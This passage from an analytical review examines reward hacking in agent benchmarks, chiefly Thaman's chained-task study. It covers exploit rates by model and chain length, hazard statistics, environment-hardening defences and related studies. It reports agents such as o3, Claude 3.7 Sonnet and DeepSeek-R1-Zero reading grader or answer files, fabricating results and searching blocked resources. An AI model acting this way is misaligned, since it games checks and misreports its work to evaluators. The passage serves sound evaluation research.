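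Thaman also says the jump at length 5 is consistent across all four task families. Each family would account for about 16 chains at that length, and even if the five exploits were spread as evenly as possible, each family would have only one or two. "Consistent" may therefore mean only that every family had at least one exploit. One exploit in 16 chains is compatible with true rates from 0.2% to 30.2%, so the true rates could differ greatly between families even if their exploit counts were similar.

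Thaman attributes the small samples to cost, at $5 to $50 per run for the most advanced models.

### Closing the openings

In a further experiment, Thaman hardened the environment in four ways and measured the effect of each change alone and of all four together.

| Change | What it does | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Leaves the environment as it was | 6.5% |
| Hardened boundaries | Protects the checking scripts and rejects badly formed submissions | 3.8% |
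| Reduced file access | Removes grader files and decoys from the agent's reach | 4.1% |
| Step verification | Checks that the agent did the required work | 4.4% |
| Randomized outputs | Changes file names or adds a one-off code that has to carry through to later files | 5.2% |
| All four together | Applies every change above | 0.8% |

Each defence on its own cut the exploit rate by between 20.0% and 41.5%. All four together cut it by 87.7%, a drop of 5.7 percentage points (interval 4.8 to 6.6), to 0.8%. If each defence had removed the same share of the remaining exploits as it did on its own, the combined rate would work out to about 1.3%. The actual rate is a little lower, so the four defences seem to work well together.

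The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Blocked agents apparently did the work honestly often enough to keep it up. In the log task, for example, o3 solved the problem properly once it could not reach the grader's answers. The low exploit rate is therefore good news for evaluators, but it does not show that the models became less inclined to cheat, because they had fewer ways to do so.

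Thaman does not break down the hardened results by chain length. If the jump at length 5 persisted in the hardened environment, weak access controls could not be its main cause. A flat rate across lengths in that environment would suggest that, without hardening, longer chains raise the exploit rate by exposing more openings.

The baseline exploit rate of 6.5% is also puzzling, because Thaman describes it as an average across all models and tasks, but the headline rates average 4.6%. The baseline might include the harder task variants, which have higher exploit rates. But harder tasks would normally lower the success rate too, and the baseline's success rate of 83.2% is almost identical to the headline average of 83.1%.

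### Newer models and other benchmarks

All 13 models are older than the current frontier, and there appears to be no published run of the benchmark on newer ones. Results from other tests suggest that its rates may not carry over to newer models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited passing runs from five other benchmarks and counted a task as a violation if any passing run involved confirmed reward hacking.

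On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the violation rate of Anthropic's models rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues warn that test conditions differed between models, so these comparisons are only descriptive. Still, the changes are too large and irregular to predict a new model's violation rate from an older model's.

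The same model can also behave very differently on different tasks. Claude Fable 5's rate was 73% on SWE-Bench Pro but 1.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which examines records of agents' work, likewise found no reward hacking in any run on a mathematics competition but flagged most runs on a tool-calling benchmark. The 0% rates for the two Claude 4.5 models on Thaman's standard tasks therefore don't show that those models never cheat. Both had rates above zero on the harder variants of the same tasks.

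### Classifier errors and gaps in the reporting

Classifier errors matter most when exploits are rare. All three false alarms in Thaman's manual review were for leakage, which is also the most common category for the models with exploit rates of 0.6% to 0.9%. Each of those models had about two flagged observations, so one false alarm would account for about half of its rate.

Missed exploits could nearly double the count of five at length 5. The review was too small to rule out a miss rate of about 7%, which would mean that about four of the 60 unflagged chains contained exploits.

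It is also unclear whether the classifier works equally well on short and long runs, because Thaman does not say how many of the 100 reviewed runs were chains. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as detectors of reward hacking. Among the models with results on every source, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of multi-turn tool use than on other material. Those collections also differed from the other material in other ways, and Thaman's classifier uses fixed rules instead of a language model. Even so, a rise or fall in measured reward hacking as chains grow longer could partly reflect changes in how well the classifier detects it.

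Some of the published details conflict:

- **Reasoning excerpts.** Thaman's main text says that an appendix reproduces agents' reasoning verbatim, but the appendix calls the passages synthetic reconstructions. Thaman reports that 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning included an explicit rationale. The passages illustrate that finding but can't serve as evidence for it.
- **Categories.** The main text names sequence manipulation (31%) and leakage (24%) as the most common exploits, together more than half. A figure caption gives sequence manipulation and tampering (19%), and also says that they make up more than half, although they add up to exactly 50%.
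- **Family rates.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of 0.3% on the data pipeline would need at least 286 observations in that family alone, more than the 275 the model seems to have had in total. The family rates may be weighted estimates, or there may have been more runs than the paper describes.

Researchers could answer most of these questions from the run logs. Thaman promised to release the logs, task specifications, classification rules and analysis scripts on publication, with access controls on some grading material. The paper's conference page links to none of them, and there appears to be no public repository. Quan and colleagues cite the benchmark but do not include it among the eleven public datasets they combine, which is weak evidence that its logs were unavailable to them. Until the logs are public, other researchers cannot count the exploits at each chain length or check at which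 step they occurred.

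## How much of the rise repetition alone would produce

A longer chain gives an agent more chances to exploit, so the share of chains with at least one exploit can rise even if the agent behaves the same way at every step. The estimates of this effect for the benchmark below are arithmetic from Thaman's published figures and do not appear in the paper.

### Compounding a constant rate

Suppose an agent exploits at each step with probability *p*, and no step affects any other. It completes one step without an exploit with probability 1 − *p*, and *L* steps with probability (1 − *p*)^*L*. The probability of at least one exploit in the chain is therefore:

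*P*(*L*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

| Per-step rate | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 5 | *L* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| 12% | 12.0% | 31.9% | 47.2% | 59.1% |

At low rates, the chain's exploit rate is close to *L* times the per-step rate. At higher rates it grows more slowly, because more of the later exploits fall in chains that already contain one. The agent is the same across each row of the table, so a rising rate per chain does not by itself show that an agent has become more prone to exploit.

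Repetition alone also widens the gap between models as the number of steps grows. At their published overall rates, GPT-4o's chance of at least one hack would rise from 0.9% at length 1 to 6.1% at length 7, and o3's from 11.8% to 58.5%. Thaman reports a much steeper rise for RL-reasoning models, but models with higher per-step rates would show a steeper rise even if chaining had no effect on any of them.

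A model with no observed exploits can appear to get worse in the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 had none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, 8.8% of seven-step chains would contain at least one exploit. Because longer chains give a rare behaviour more chances to occur, an evaluator who saw no exploits in a modest number of single tasks and a few in long chains might wrongly conclude that chaining had changed the model's conduct.

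### Predicted rates at length 5

The table applies the formula to each model, treating the model's published exploit rate as a constant per-step rate. The last column assumes that a chain stops at the first failed step, which lowers the prediction, as explained below.

| Model | Published rate | Predicted, all five steps | Predicted, stopping at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
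| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 18.0% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 21.0% | 15.3% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 29.7% | 23.2% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 30.8% | 22.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 35.5% | 27.0% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 46.6% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 52.7% | 38.5% |
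| **Average** | **4.6%** | **19.1%** | **14.4%** |

If every chain runs to the end, repetition alone would produce reward hacking in an average of about 19% of chains, or 12 of the 65 at length 5. Thaman reports 8.1%, or about five chains. If the published rates were exact and the steps independent, a count of five or fewer would occur less than 1% of the time.

Compounding the models' average rate of 4.6% gives 20.9%, which overstates the 19.1% found by compounding each model's rate and then averaging, because the formula flattens as *p* grows. The error is larger when the models' rates differ more. If one model never exploits and another exploits at 20% of steps, their average rate is 10%, which compounds to 41% over five steps. The true average for their chains is 34%, since the first model's rate stays at zero and the second's rises to 67%.

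A rate of 8.1% over five steps corresponds to a constant per-step rate of 1 − (1 − 0.081)^(1/5), or about 1.7%. Scaling all 13 published rates down by the same factor until the predicted average is 8.1% also gives a mean of 1.7%. Both figures are well below the published average of 4.6%.

### Per chain or per step

Thaman's stated unit is the whole chain, so the 8.1% most naturally means that 8.1% of five-step chains contained an exploit. If so, the results contain no evidence that chaining raised the per-step rate, and repetition alone would produce a figure higher than the published one.

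If 8.1% is instead the share of steps with an exploit, it is directly comparable with the 4.6%, and chaining may have raised the rate by about three-quarters. The published figure doesn't show which reading is correct, because 8.1% is not a whole number of either the 65 chains or their 325 steps. The stated unit supports the first reading, but only the run logs could confirm it.

Even on the first reading, there are several reasons for caution.

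The published rates probably combine single steps with whole chains, so they are not pure per-step rates, but the effect is limited. The rates imply about 163 exploits across all models. Thaman describes a plateau or slight fall after length 5, so 8.1% is probably close to the highest average at any length. If 8.1% of the 455 chains had contained exploits, they would account for about 37 of the 163. The remaining 126 exploits over 3,120 independent steps give a rate of 4.0%, still more than twice 1.7%.

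When steps have different rates, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_L). Unequal rates give a slightly higher result than equal rates with the same average. Five steps at 5% give 22.6%, while four at 0% and one at 25% give 25%. Unequal rates could explain the low figure at length 5 only if the step missing from those chains, presumably step 6, accounted for about two-thirds of the exploits in independent tasks. But the rate would then jump at length 6, where Thaman reports a plateau.

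At a constant per-step exploit rate averaging 1.7%, about four of the 65 chains of length 4 would contain exploits, rising to five of 65 at length 5, six at length 6 and seven at length 7. The rise would be steady, without the sharp jump and plateau that Thaman describes. But the predicted counts differ by only one chain between successive lengths, so chance could easily produce both the jump and the plateau.

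### The hazard

The 1.7% figure may also understate the share of steps with an exploit. If a few agents exploit repeatedly within the same chain, that share could be much higher. More chains would not fix this, because a count of chains with at least one exploit includes only the first exploit in each.

The quantity that such a count does measure is the hazard. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before some event, the hazard is the chance that the event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. For a chain, the hazard at step *k*, written *h_k*, is the probability of an exploit at that step among runs that reached it with no earlier exploit. The rate for a completed chain is then:

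*P*(*L*) = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*_L)

This holds even if the steps differ or one affects the next. Under repetition alone, the hazard is the same at every step. If it rises along the chain, an agent that has not yet exploited is more likely to do so at later steps, whatever the reason. Measuring the hazard can therefore separate a change in behaviour from accumulation, which measuring the rate per chain cannot do.

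It also helps interpret the slight fall Thaman reports at lengths 6 and 7. Extra steps cannot remove an exploit from a chain, so even if the hazard at step 6 were zero, the rate would stay where it was at step 5. A real fall would mean that the first five steps went differently in longer chains, perhaps because the chains used different tasks or the agents had less time per step. With 65 chains at each length, chance is a simpler explanation.

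Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this method to a different kind of lapse. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a reward of 1 and end the run, or wait for a reward of 2 at the end. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, 6.2% took the reward at the first opportunity and 17.6% took it at some point. (The raw counts give 16.6%, a discrepancy that the paper does not explain.)

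If the hazard had stayed at its first-step rate of 6.2%, about 72% of the agents would have taken the reward by step 20. The published total implies an average hazard of about 0.7% after the first step. An evaluator who compounded the first-step rate would therefore have overestimated the total by a factor of four.

The hazard in pooled results can fall even if no individual agent becomes steadier, because the agents most prone to take the reward tend to do so early, leaving a group less prone to take it. In Thaman's benchmark, if every model kept its published rate at every step, the pooled hazard would still fall from 4.6% at step 1 to 3.8% at step 5, because a growing share of the runs still without an exploit would come from models that rarely exploit. Evaluators should therefore estimate the hazard for each model separately or, as Bogdanov and colleagues did, fit a statistical model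 that includes terms for the model family and the test conditions.

### Chains that end early

If a chain stops at a failed step, the agent has no chance to exploit at the remaining ones. Thaman doesn't say whether chains stopped. If they did, and every step had the average success rate of 83.1%, only 48% of chains would reach step 5, and a five-step chain would average 3.6 attempted steps. Repeating the calculation with each model's own success rate lowers the predicted average from 19.1% to 14.4%, as shown in the last column of the table. The lower figure assumes that success and exploitation at a step are unrelated.

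Under that version of repetition, about nine chains of length 5 would be expected to contain exploits. Five or fewer would then occur by chance roughly 7% of the time, so the shortfall is no longer strong evidence that chaining lowered the hazard, though there is still no visible increase in it.

Statisticians call a run censored when observation ends before the event could occur. The standard remedy is to count a run only at the steps it reached. Suppose 100 chains begin, 40 reach step 5 without an exploit, and four of those have their first exploit there. The hazard at step 5 is four in 40, or 10%, whereas dividing by all 100 chains would give 4%.

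The remedy works if the runs that ended would have behaved like those that continued, which is doubtful for reward hacking. An agent that fails step 3 might also have struggled at step 5 and been more likely to invent a result there. The chains that reach late steps would then come from agents with less need to cheat, and the estimated hazard would be too low.

If a chain continues after a failure, an agent can keep working long after honest success has become unlikely. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and found that the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, while the visible failure typically came much later. Such runs still offer chances to exploit, but under worse conditions than a fresh task.

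### Half-lives for long tasks

The same reasoning appeared earlier in research on whether agents can complete long tasks at all. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time.

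Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This is the compounding formula with failures in place of exploits. Under this model, the task length for 80% success should be 32% of the length for 50% success. In METR's data, these lengths were 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

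In Ord's model, the total length of the work determines the risk, so dividing an hour into six parts or sixty makes no difference. The formula for chains instead assigns a rate to each step, whatever its size. If the risk of an exploit depends on the amount of work, seven short steps might carry less risk than one long one, and chain length would be a poor measure of exposure.

Ord later withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), where he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change with time. Its shape parameter is 1 when the hazard is constant and lower when the hazard falls. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If the hazard does fall, an agent does better on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones, than a constant rate would suggest.

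Ord had raised a problem with this conclusion in a footnote to the original paper. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. Agents tend to fail the hard ones early in the range of task lengths, so the average success rate declines more slowly for longer tasks, even if the hazard within each task is constant. Pooling models with different exploit rates has the same effect.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves researchers have fitted to success rates are compatible with constant or rising hazards within tasks, even when they appear to show falling ones. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard but the tasks differed in difficulty, and a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.532. A shape estimate of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that the hazard falls as an agent works.

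Zhao proposes using repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, the chance of succeeding twice at a task of length *t* equals the chance of succeeding once at a task of length 2*t*. If double successes are more common than that, the hazard rises within the task. The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.

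On METR's data, none of the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence showed a falling hazard at the 95% level. For five leading models in an older release of the data, comparisons between runs in separate batches pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When the analysis used only times from people who had done the tasks, it couldn't rule out a constant hazard for any of the ten leading models. The mathematical point is more secure than the empirical one, since nobody can verify the assumptions from the data.

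Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. Chained tests come closer to this than METR's collection of separate tasks, because the same early steps can appear in chains of different lengths. If evaluators also record which step had the first exploit, they can estimate the hazard directly instead of inferring it from a curve. Averages for whole chains, like those in Thaman's paper, don't show which step that was.

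### Estimating rare behaviour from short tests

Because the effects of repetition are predictable, evaluators may be able to forecast them from short tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to models that answer very large numbers of queries. A model may behave well in a thousand test queries and still produce something dangerous in a billion real ones.

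They start from the idea that each query has some probability, possibly very small, of eliciting a behaviour, rather than simply succeeding or failing. The risk that at least one of *n* queries elicits it is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p_n*), the same formula as for a chain of unequal steps. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test set may contain none of them.

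Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability for each test query, either from repeated answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. They transform the ten highest estimates so that the upper end of the distribution should lie close to a straight line, then extend that line to much larger numbers of queries. For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

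The researchers also forecast the total risk over all the queries. With 1,000 test queries, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 300. Extrapolating from typical behaviour can therefore be badly wrong when the risk is concentrated in unusual cases.

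The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. The researchers used 100,000 different system prompts and predicted the highest probability of a misaligned answer. Their predictions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

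These forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Chained tasks can violate this assumption, because an agent at step 5 works from its own files and may have its earlier actions in view. A thousand independent tasks might give a precise exploit rate that is still of little use for predicting the rate in chained tasks.

Independent tasks are enough if chaining leaves the hazard at each step unchanged. For that to hold, each step must involve the same work, equally good inputs, and the same opportunities to cheat as it would alone, and earlier conduct must have no influence on it. Evaluators could then measure each step separately, combine the rates with the formula for unequal steps, and predict the result for a chain of any length. They would also learn which steps are exploited most often, which they can't tell from a single score for the whole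 chain.

Thaman's data may already allow this comparison. Each model seems to have attempted 240 independent steps, but its five chains at length 5 contain at most 25 steps. The independent results could be used to predict a hacking rate for each model and chain length. Any excess over that prediction in the chains would measure what chaining adds beyond repetition. The average at length 5 suggests no such excess, but the published figures don't include the rates at each step needed for a proper test.

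## Later steps that are harder to do or to check

Thaman reports that the share of chains with an exploit jumps at length 5. If agents exploited at a constant rate, the share would climb smoothly. Thaman's chains grow by adding steps at the end, and the later steps are a different kind of work. In every family, step 5 is the first that Thaman marks as having a hidden check. A five-step chain therefore differs from a four-step chain in both length and type of task, so comparing the two can't show which difference causes the jump.

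### From checkable to uncheckable work

Thaman attributes the jump to the type of task. In the first four steps, an agent can test its own output, for instance by counting rows or comparing a file with its schema. At step 5, the grader applies criteria the agent can't see. In the data pipeline, it evaluates the model on hidden data, and in log forensics, it runs the agent's repair script on new payloads. In performance optimization, it checks whether the program stays within a memory limit, and in multi-file reconstruction, it tries the repair on new corruptions. Thaman calls this a "phase transition" from work the agent can check to work it has to submit unchecked, and argues that this strengthens the incentive to take a shortcut.

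An agent given step 5 on its own is just as unable to check its work as one that reaches it in a chain, so the exploit rate on lone fifth steps should be high too. If each independent instance has six steps, the 13 models attempted 520 lone fifth steps, eight times the number of five-step chains. A high exploit rate on those steps would mean that single-task tests could have found the same behaviour. If the rate was low on lone fifth steps but high on the fifth steps of chains, chaining itself would be affecting the rate. Thaman does not publish rates by step, but other details allow some indirect tests.

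The performance optimization family fits the explanation badly. According to Thaman's specification, its grader runs hidden functional tests at step 3 and hidden adversarial inputs at step 4, although neither step carries the mark. If hidden checks drive exploits, the exploit rate in this family should start rising at length 3. Thaman says the jump comes at length 5 in all four families, but the data are too sparse to distinguish the two patterns.

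Step 6 also has a hidden check, so the rate should keep rising. Suppose 3% of four-step chains contained an exploit (an invented figure). The hazard at step 5 would then have to be 5.3% to reach the published rate of 8.1% at length 5. The same hazard at step 6 would raise the rate to 12.9%, or about eight of 65 chains, but Thaman reports a plateau or slight fall. This is only mild evidence against the explanation. Even with a true rate of 12.9%, five or fewer of the 65 chains would contain an exploit 14% of the time, and the hazard at step 6 would be lower if the agents most inclined to cheat had already done so.

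MicroRHB's chains of small exercises could provide a better test. Thaman says they show the same qualitative trend with chain length, at lower exploit rates. Their published design doesn't introduce hidden data at the fifth position, so if their exploit rate also jumps at length 5, something other than the hidden checks must be responsible. If the rate only rises gradually, repetition could explain the rise, and Thaman's reading of the larger projects could still be right. Either is possible, because the paper gives a MicroRHB rate only for length 5.

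Some fifth steps may also be nearly impossible to do honestly. In the data pipeline, the agent has to report how well its model performs, and its figures must match the grader's results on hidden data. The listed inputs are the model and a report format, with no evaluation data. In multi-file reconstruction, the agent has to report on corrupted files that only the grader holds. An honest agent could do little more than estimate these results. The high success rates don't rule this out. If the fifth step always failed in both families, an agent could still pass 22 of the 24 separate steps, or 91.7%, which is above the best published success rate of 88.5%. An exploit on such a step would resemble those in ImpossibleBench, where honest work cannot pass.

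It also isn't obvious that hiding a check makes cheating more attractive. An agent that can't see the check gets no feedback on honest work, but it also doesn't know what it would have to fake. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in ImpossibleBench, successful cheating fell to nearly zero. They counted only cheating that passed, so their agents may have tried to cheat more often than the result suggests. Thaman also counts failed attempts.

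Agents can be more tempted to cheat when they can see how their work is checked. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a data-entry task in which one of the articles to summarise was an empty file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring script, saw that it tested only the format, and made up a summary. DeepSeek-R1-Zero likewise read the checking script before making up its model results. Both agents had learned that the check was weak before they faked their work, which is a different situation from facing a strict check they couldn't see.

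### Standard and hard variants

Thaman also varied difficulty directly. The hard variant of a step has two to ten times as much data as the standard one, more decoys, tighter limits on time and memory, adversarial inputs, stricter format rules and more hidden checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on standard variants and 23 on hard ones. Thaman says the hard variants add only honest work and leave the available exploits unchanged.

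| Model | Standard (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

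The average exploit rate doubles on the hard variants, from 4.6% to 9.2% (calculated from the table). Thaman reports *p* below 0.0001 for a Fisher's exact test on the combined results, and *p* below 0.001 for a sign test, which uses only the direction of each change. If rises and falls were equally likely, all 13 models' rates would rise only about once in 8,000 times. Hard variants clearly produce more exploits, but the tests don't show why. All the models faced the same kinds of task, so a few tempting decoys could have raised every rate.

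Thaman acknowledges that neither Claude 4.5 model's increase is statistically significant on its own. Each model seems to have had 275 observations on standard variants. If each had as many on hard variants, Sonnet's 1.8% would be five exploits and Opus's 1.2% would be about three, compared with none on standard variants. A split of five to none would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and three to none about 25% of the time. The combined split of eight to none would occur less than 1% of the time, so the models' behaviour probably did change.

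Difficulty therefore seems to have exposed exploits that chain length did not, since neither model exploited in any standard chain. But the test of length was small, with only 35 chains per model. If 1.8% of Sonnet's chains would normally contain an exploit, a set of 35 would contain none about 53% of the time.

For the whole group of models, hard variants seem to expose exploits with fewer tool calls than five-step chains. Their average exploit rate is 9.2%, slightly above the 8.1% for the chains. Thaman does not specify whether most of the hard observations were single steps. If they were, one hard step of about 23 tool calls exposed as much cheating as five standard steps totalling about 60.

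Thaman interprets the results as showing a "complexity threshold", below which some models' training suppresses reward hacking. Two levels of difficulty can't establish a threshold, because a gradual rise in reward hacking would fit the same two points. Training still matters on the hard variants, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate is less than a tenth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

The experiment also does not isolate effort. A tighter time limit can make honest work fail as well as make it more demanding. Additional hidden checks introduce the same change that Thaman uses to explain step 5. The decoys cast doubt on the claim that the available exploits stayed the same, because one of Thaman's own defences removes decoys in case agents use them. The median number of tool calls is incomplete evidence about effort because it comes only from runs that succeeded honestly, and agents may have given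 up or cheated on the most demanding instances.

### When the shortcut is cheap enough

Thaman's broader explanation is that an agent exploits when the shortcut is simple relative to honest work. A small model makes this concrete. Let *H* be the number of tool calls that honest work takes and *X* the number that the shortcut takes. Let *R* be the agent's reluctance to cheat, measured as the number of extra calls it would make to avoid cheating. If both routes are equally likely to succeed, the agent cheats when:

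*H* − *X* > *R*

In the log task, honest work takes about eight calls and copying takes two. In the table, a two-call shortcut is also assumed for Thaman's median tasks, and the values of *R* are invented.

| Task | *H* | *X* | Calls saved | *R* = 5 | *R* = 15 | *R* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log task | 8 | 2 | 6 | Cheats | Honest | Honest |
| Median standard task | 12 | 2 | 10 | Cheats | Honest | Honest |
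| Median hard task | 23 | 2 | 21 | Cheats | Cheats | Honest |

The agent with *R* = 15 appears completely honest until the tasks get hard. Its reluctance is the same in every row, so a higher exploit rate on harder tasks, or on harder steps late in a chain, doesn't by itself mean the agent has become more inclined to cheat.

The chance of success matters as well as the number of calls. If a 23-call honest method works 60% of the time, each success takes about 38 calls on average. Hidden checks could affect the comparison, because an agent that can't test its work has less reason to expect honest work to pass.

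The model leaves out how agents learn how hard each option is. In the log task, o3 found the answer file while listing a folder's contents, and an agent that never looked there would not have known about the shortcut. Thaman allows for this by saying that simplicity depends on the agent's "effective search process", but that process is hard to measure separately from the cheating it is supposed to explain.

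*Hack-Verifiable Environments* offers a more direct test, because one of its experiments changed the cost of the shortcut and left the honest task alone. Agents played Wordle with a solution file at one of six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the hardest, the file was in a crowded set of folders, in encrypted form, with the key stored elsewhere. Each of five models played 30 games per level, and cheating fell as the file became harder to reach, as the cost account predicts. (In a separate experiment, cheating generally rose as the games themselves became harder.)

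However, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 cheated in every game when the prompt gave the file's location and in none at any other level. At the next level up, they could have found the file with one command to list the home folder. That one extra step seems unlikely to explain a drop from 100% to zero. The models may not have looked, or they may have taken the directions in the prompt as permission.

Harder tasks can also make the shortcut harder. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, and counted an exploit when the submitted program passed every test, including the wrong one. Averaged across models, the easy problems had one of the three highest exploit rates among the eight settings, and the hard problems did not. An exploit still required passing all the correct tests, which models may have been unable to do on the hard problems.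 In the terms of the small model, *X* rises with *H*, so difficulty need not increase cheating.

Newer models provide some evidence that agents cheat more when honest work is harder. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) asked agents to plan 20 changes to large software projects, after removing the later project history that would contain the solutions. Nearly every model tried to find the solutions anyway, by searching old versions, the rest of the disk or the blocked network. These searches typically began after honest work had stalled. No model searched for solutions on two tasks that required only tiny edits, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, almost never searched for solutions on any task.

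Gui did not formally test the link with difficulty. The study measures difficulty by how much scores vary between runs, but that variation is low both for tasks that always fail and for tasks that always succeed. One run also complicates the claim that agents take shortcuts when they are stuck. GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that a published fix existed and tried to download it. When the download failed, it worked out a fix by analysing the code, so it seems to have been capable of the honest work from the start.

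### When more data means less cheating

Thaman's hard variants have larger datasets and higher exploit rates. In *BAITBENCH*, reward hacking fell as datasets grew.

Its agents have to predict a target from a table with 50 numerical features per row. They try to get the best score on a public test set, whose answers they can see but must not use in their predictions. Each task contains a shortcut that raises the public score but doesn't help on a held-out test set that the agents never see.

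| Task | Shortcut | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | Average the known results for the same entity, such as a user or device | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | Copy the result from an almost identical training row | 72.5% |
| No signal | Fit the public labels, which are random | 16.3% |

Seven agents each attempted 180 runs, spread evenly over the three tasks and three dataset sizes. Half the runs included a warning against such shortcuts. Across all tasks, the rate of reward hacking was 70.7% with 100 rows, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Entity overlap did not follow this pattern. The paper suggests that larger datasets make the genuine signal easier to find, but that agents still take the shortcut when it remains the easiest way to get a high score.

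The entity task's construction supports this explanation. With 100 rows, the task has only 20 entities, each with four nearly identical training rows and one test row. An honest agent must therefore estimate the effects of 50 features from about 20 distinct examples, which is nearly impossible. With 100,000 rows, it has 20,000 distinct examples, and honest prediction becomes feasible.

Even so, honest work remains less accurate than the shortcut in this task, even with more data. The features account for about 40% of the variance in the target, the identity of the entity for another 40%, and noise for the rest. If the target's standard deviation is 1, these shares imply a typical error of about 0.77 for a perfect honest model and about 0.50 for averaging an entity's four training rows.

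Copying also keeps its advantage in the near-duplicate task, but the rows have no identifiers, so finding a match takes more searching as the table grows. That may be why agents copied less often in larger datasets.

In the no-signal task, some of the fall may occur because larger test sets reduce the effect of luck, rather than because agents choose differently. The smallest public test set has 20 random labels, and the accuracy of pure guesses on it has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. An agent that tries many models will soon find one that scores well by luck. With 20,000 labels, the standard deviation is about 0.35 points, so luck can barely raise the score. This also makes large gaps between public and held-out scores rarer, and the judges use those gaps as evidence of reward hacking.

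*BAITBENCH*'s rates are not comparable with Thaman's. Its judges count a submission as reward hacking even if the agent came to rely on the shortcut through ordinary optimization, without deliberately exploiting it. The judges also make mistakes. Each of the two main judges agreed with human annotators on 19 of 25 cases, which were selected largely because they were difficult.

The two results need not conflict. A larger dataset gives both Thaman's agents and those in *BAITBENCH* more material to process, but it also gives the *BAITBENCH* agents more evidence to learn from. In both studies, reward hacking was more common where honest work was harder.

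That agreement supports the cost account less than it seems to, because the interpretation came after the results. If a larger dataset can make honest work either harder or easier, the account can't predict the effect of dataset size until someone measures the difficulty independently. That would require measuring how many calls each route takes and how often it succeeds, ideally in separate runs where the other route is unavailable. Neither study reports these measurements.

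Chaining can itself make later steps harder. An agent that failed earlier in a chain may have to attempt the fifth step with its own faulty files, whereas an agent given the fifth step on its own gets correct files from the evaluator. Chaining could therefore raise the exploit rate at late steps without making agents more willing to cheat.

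## Whether one exploit leads to the next

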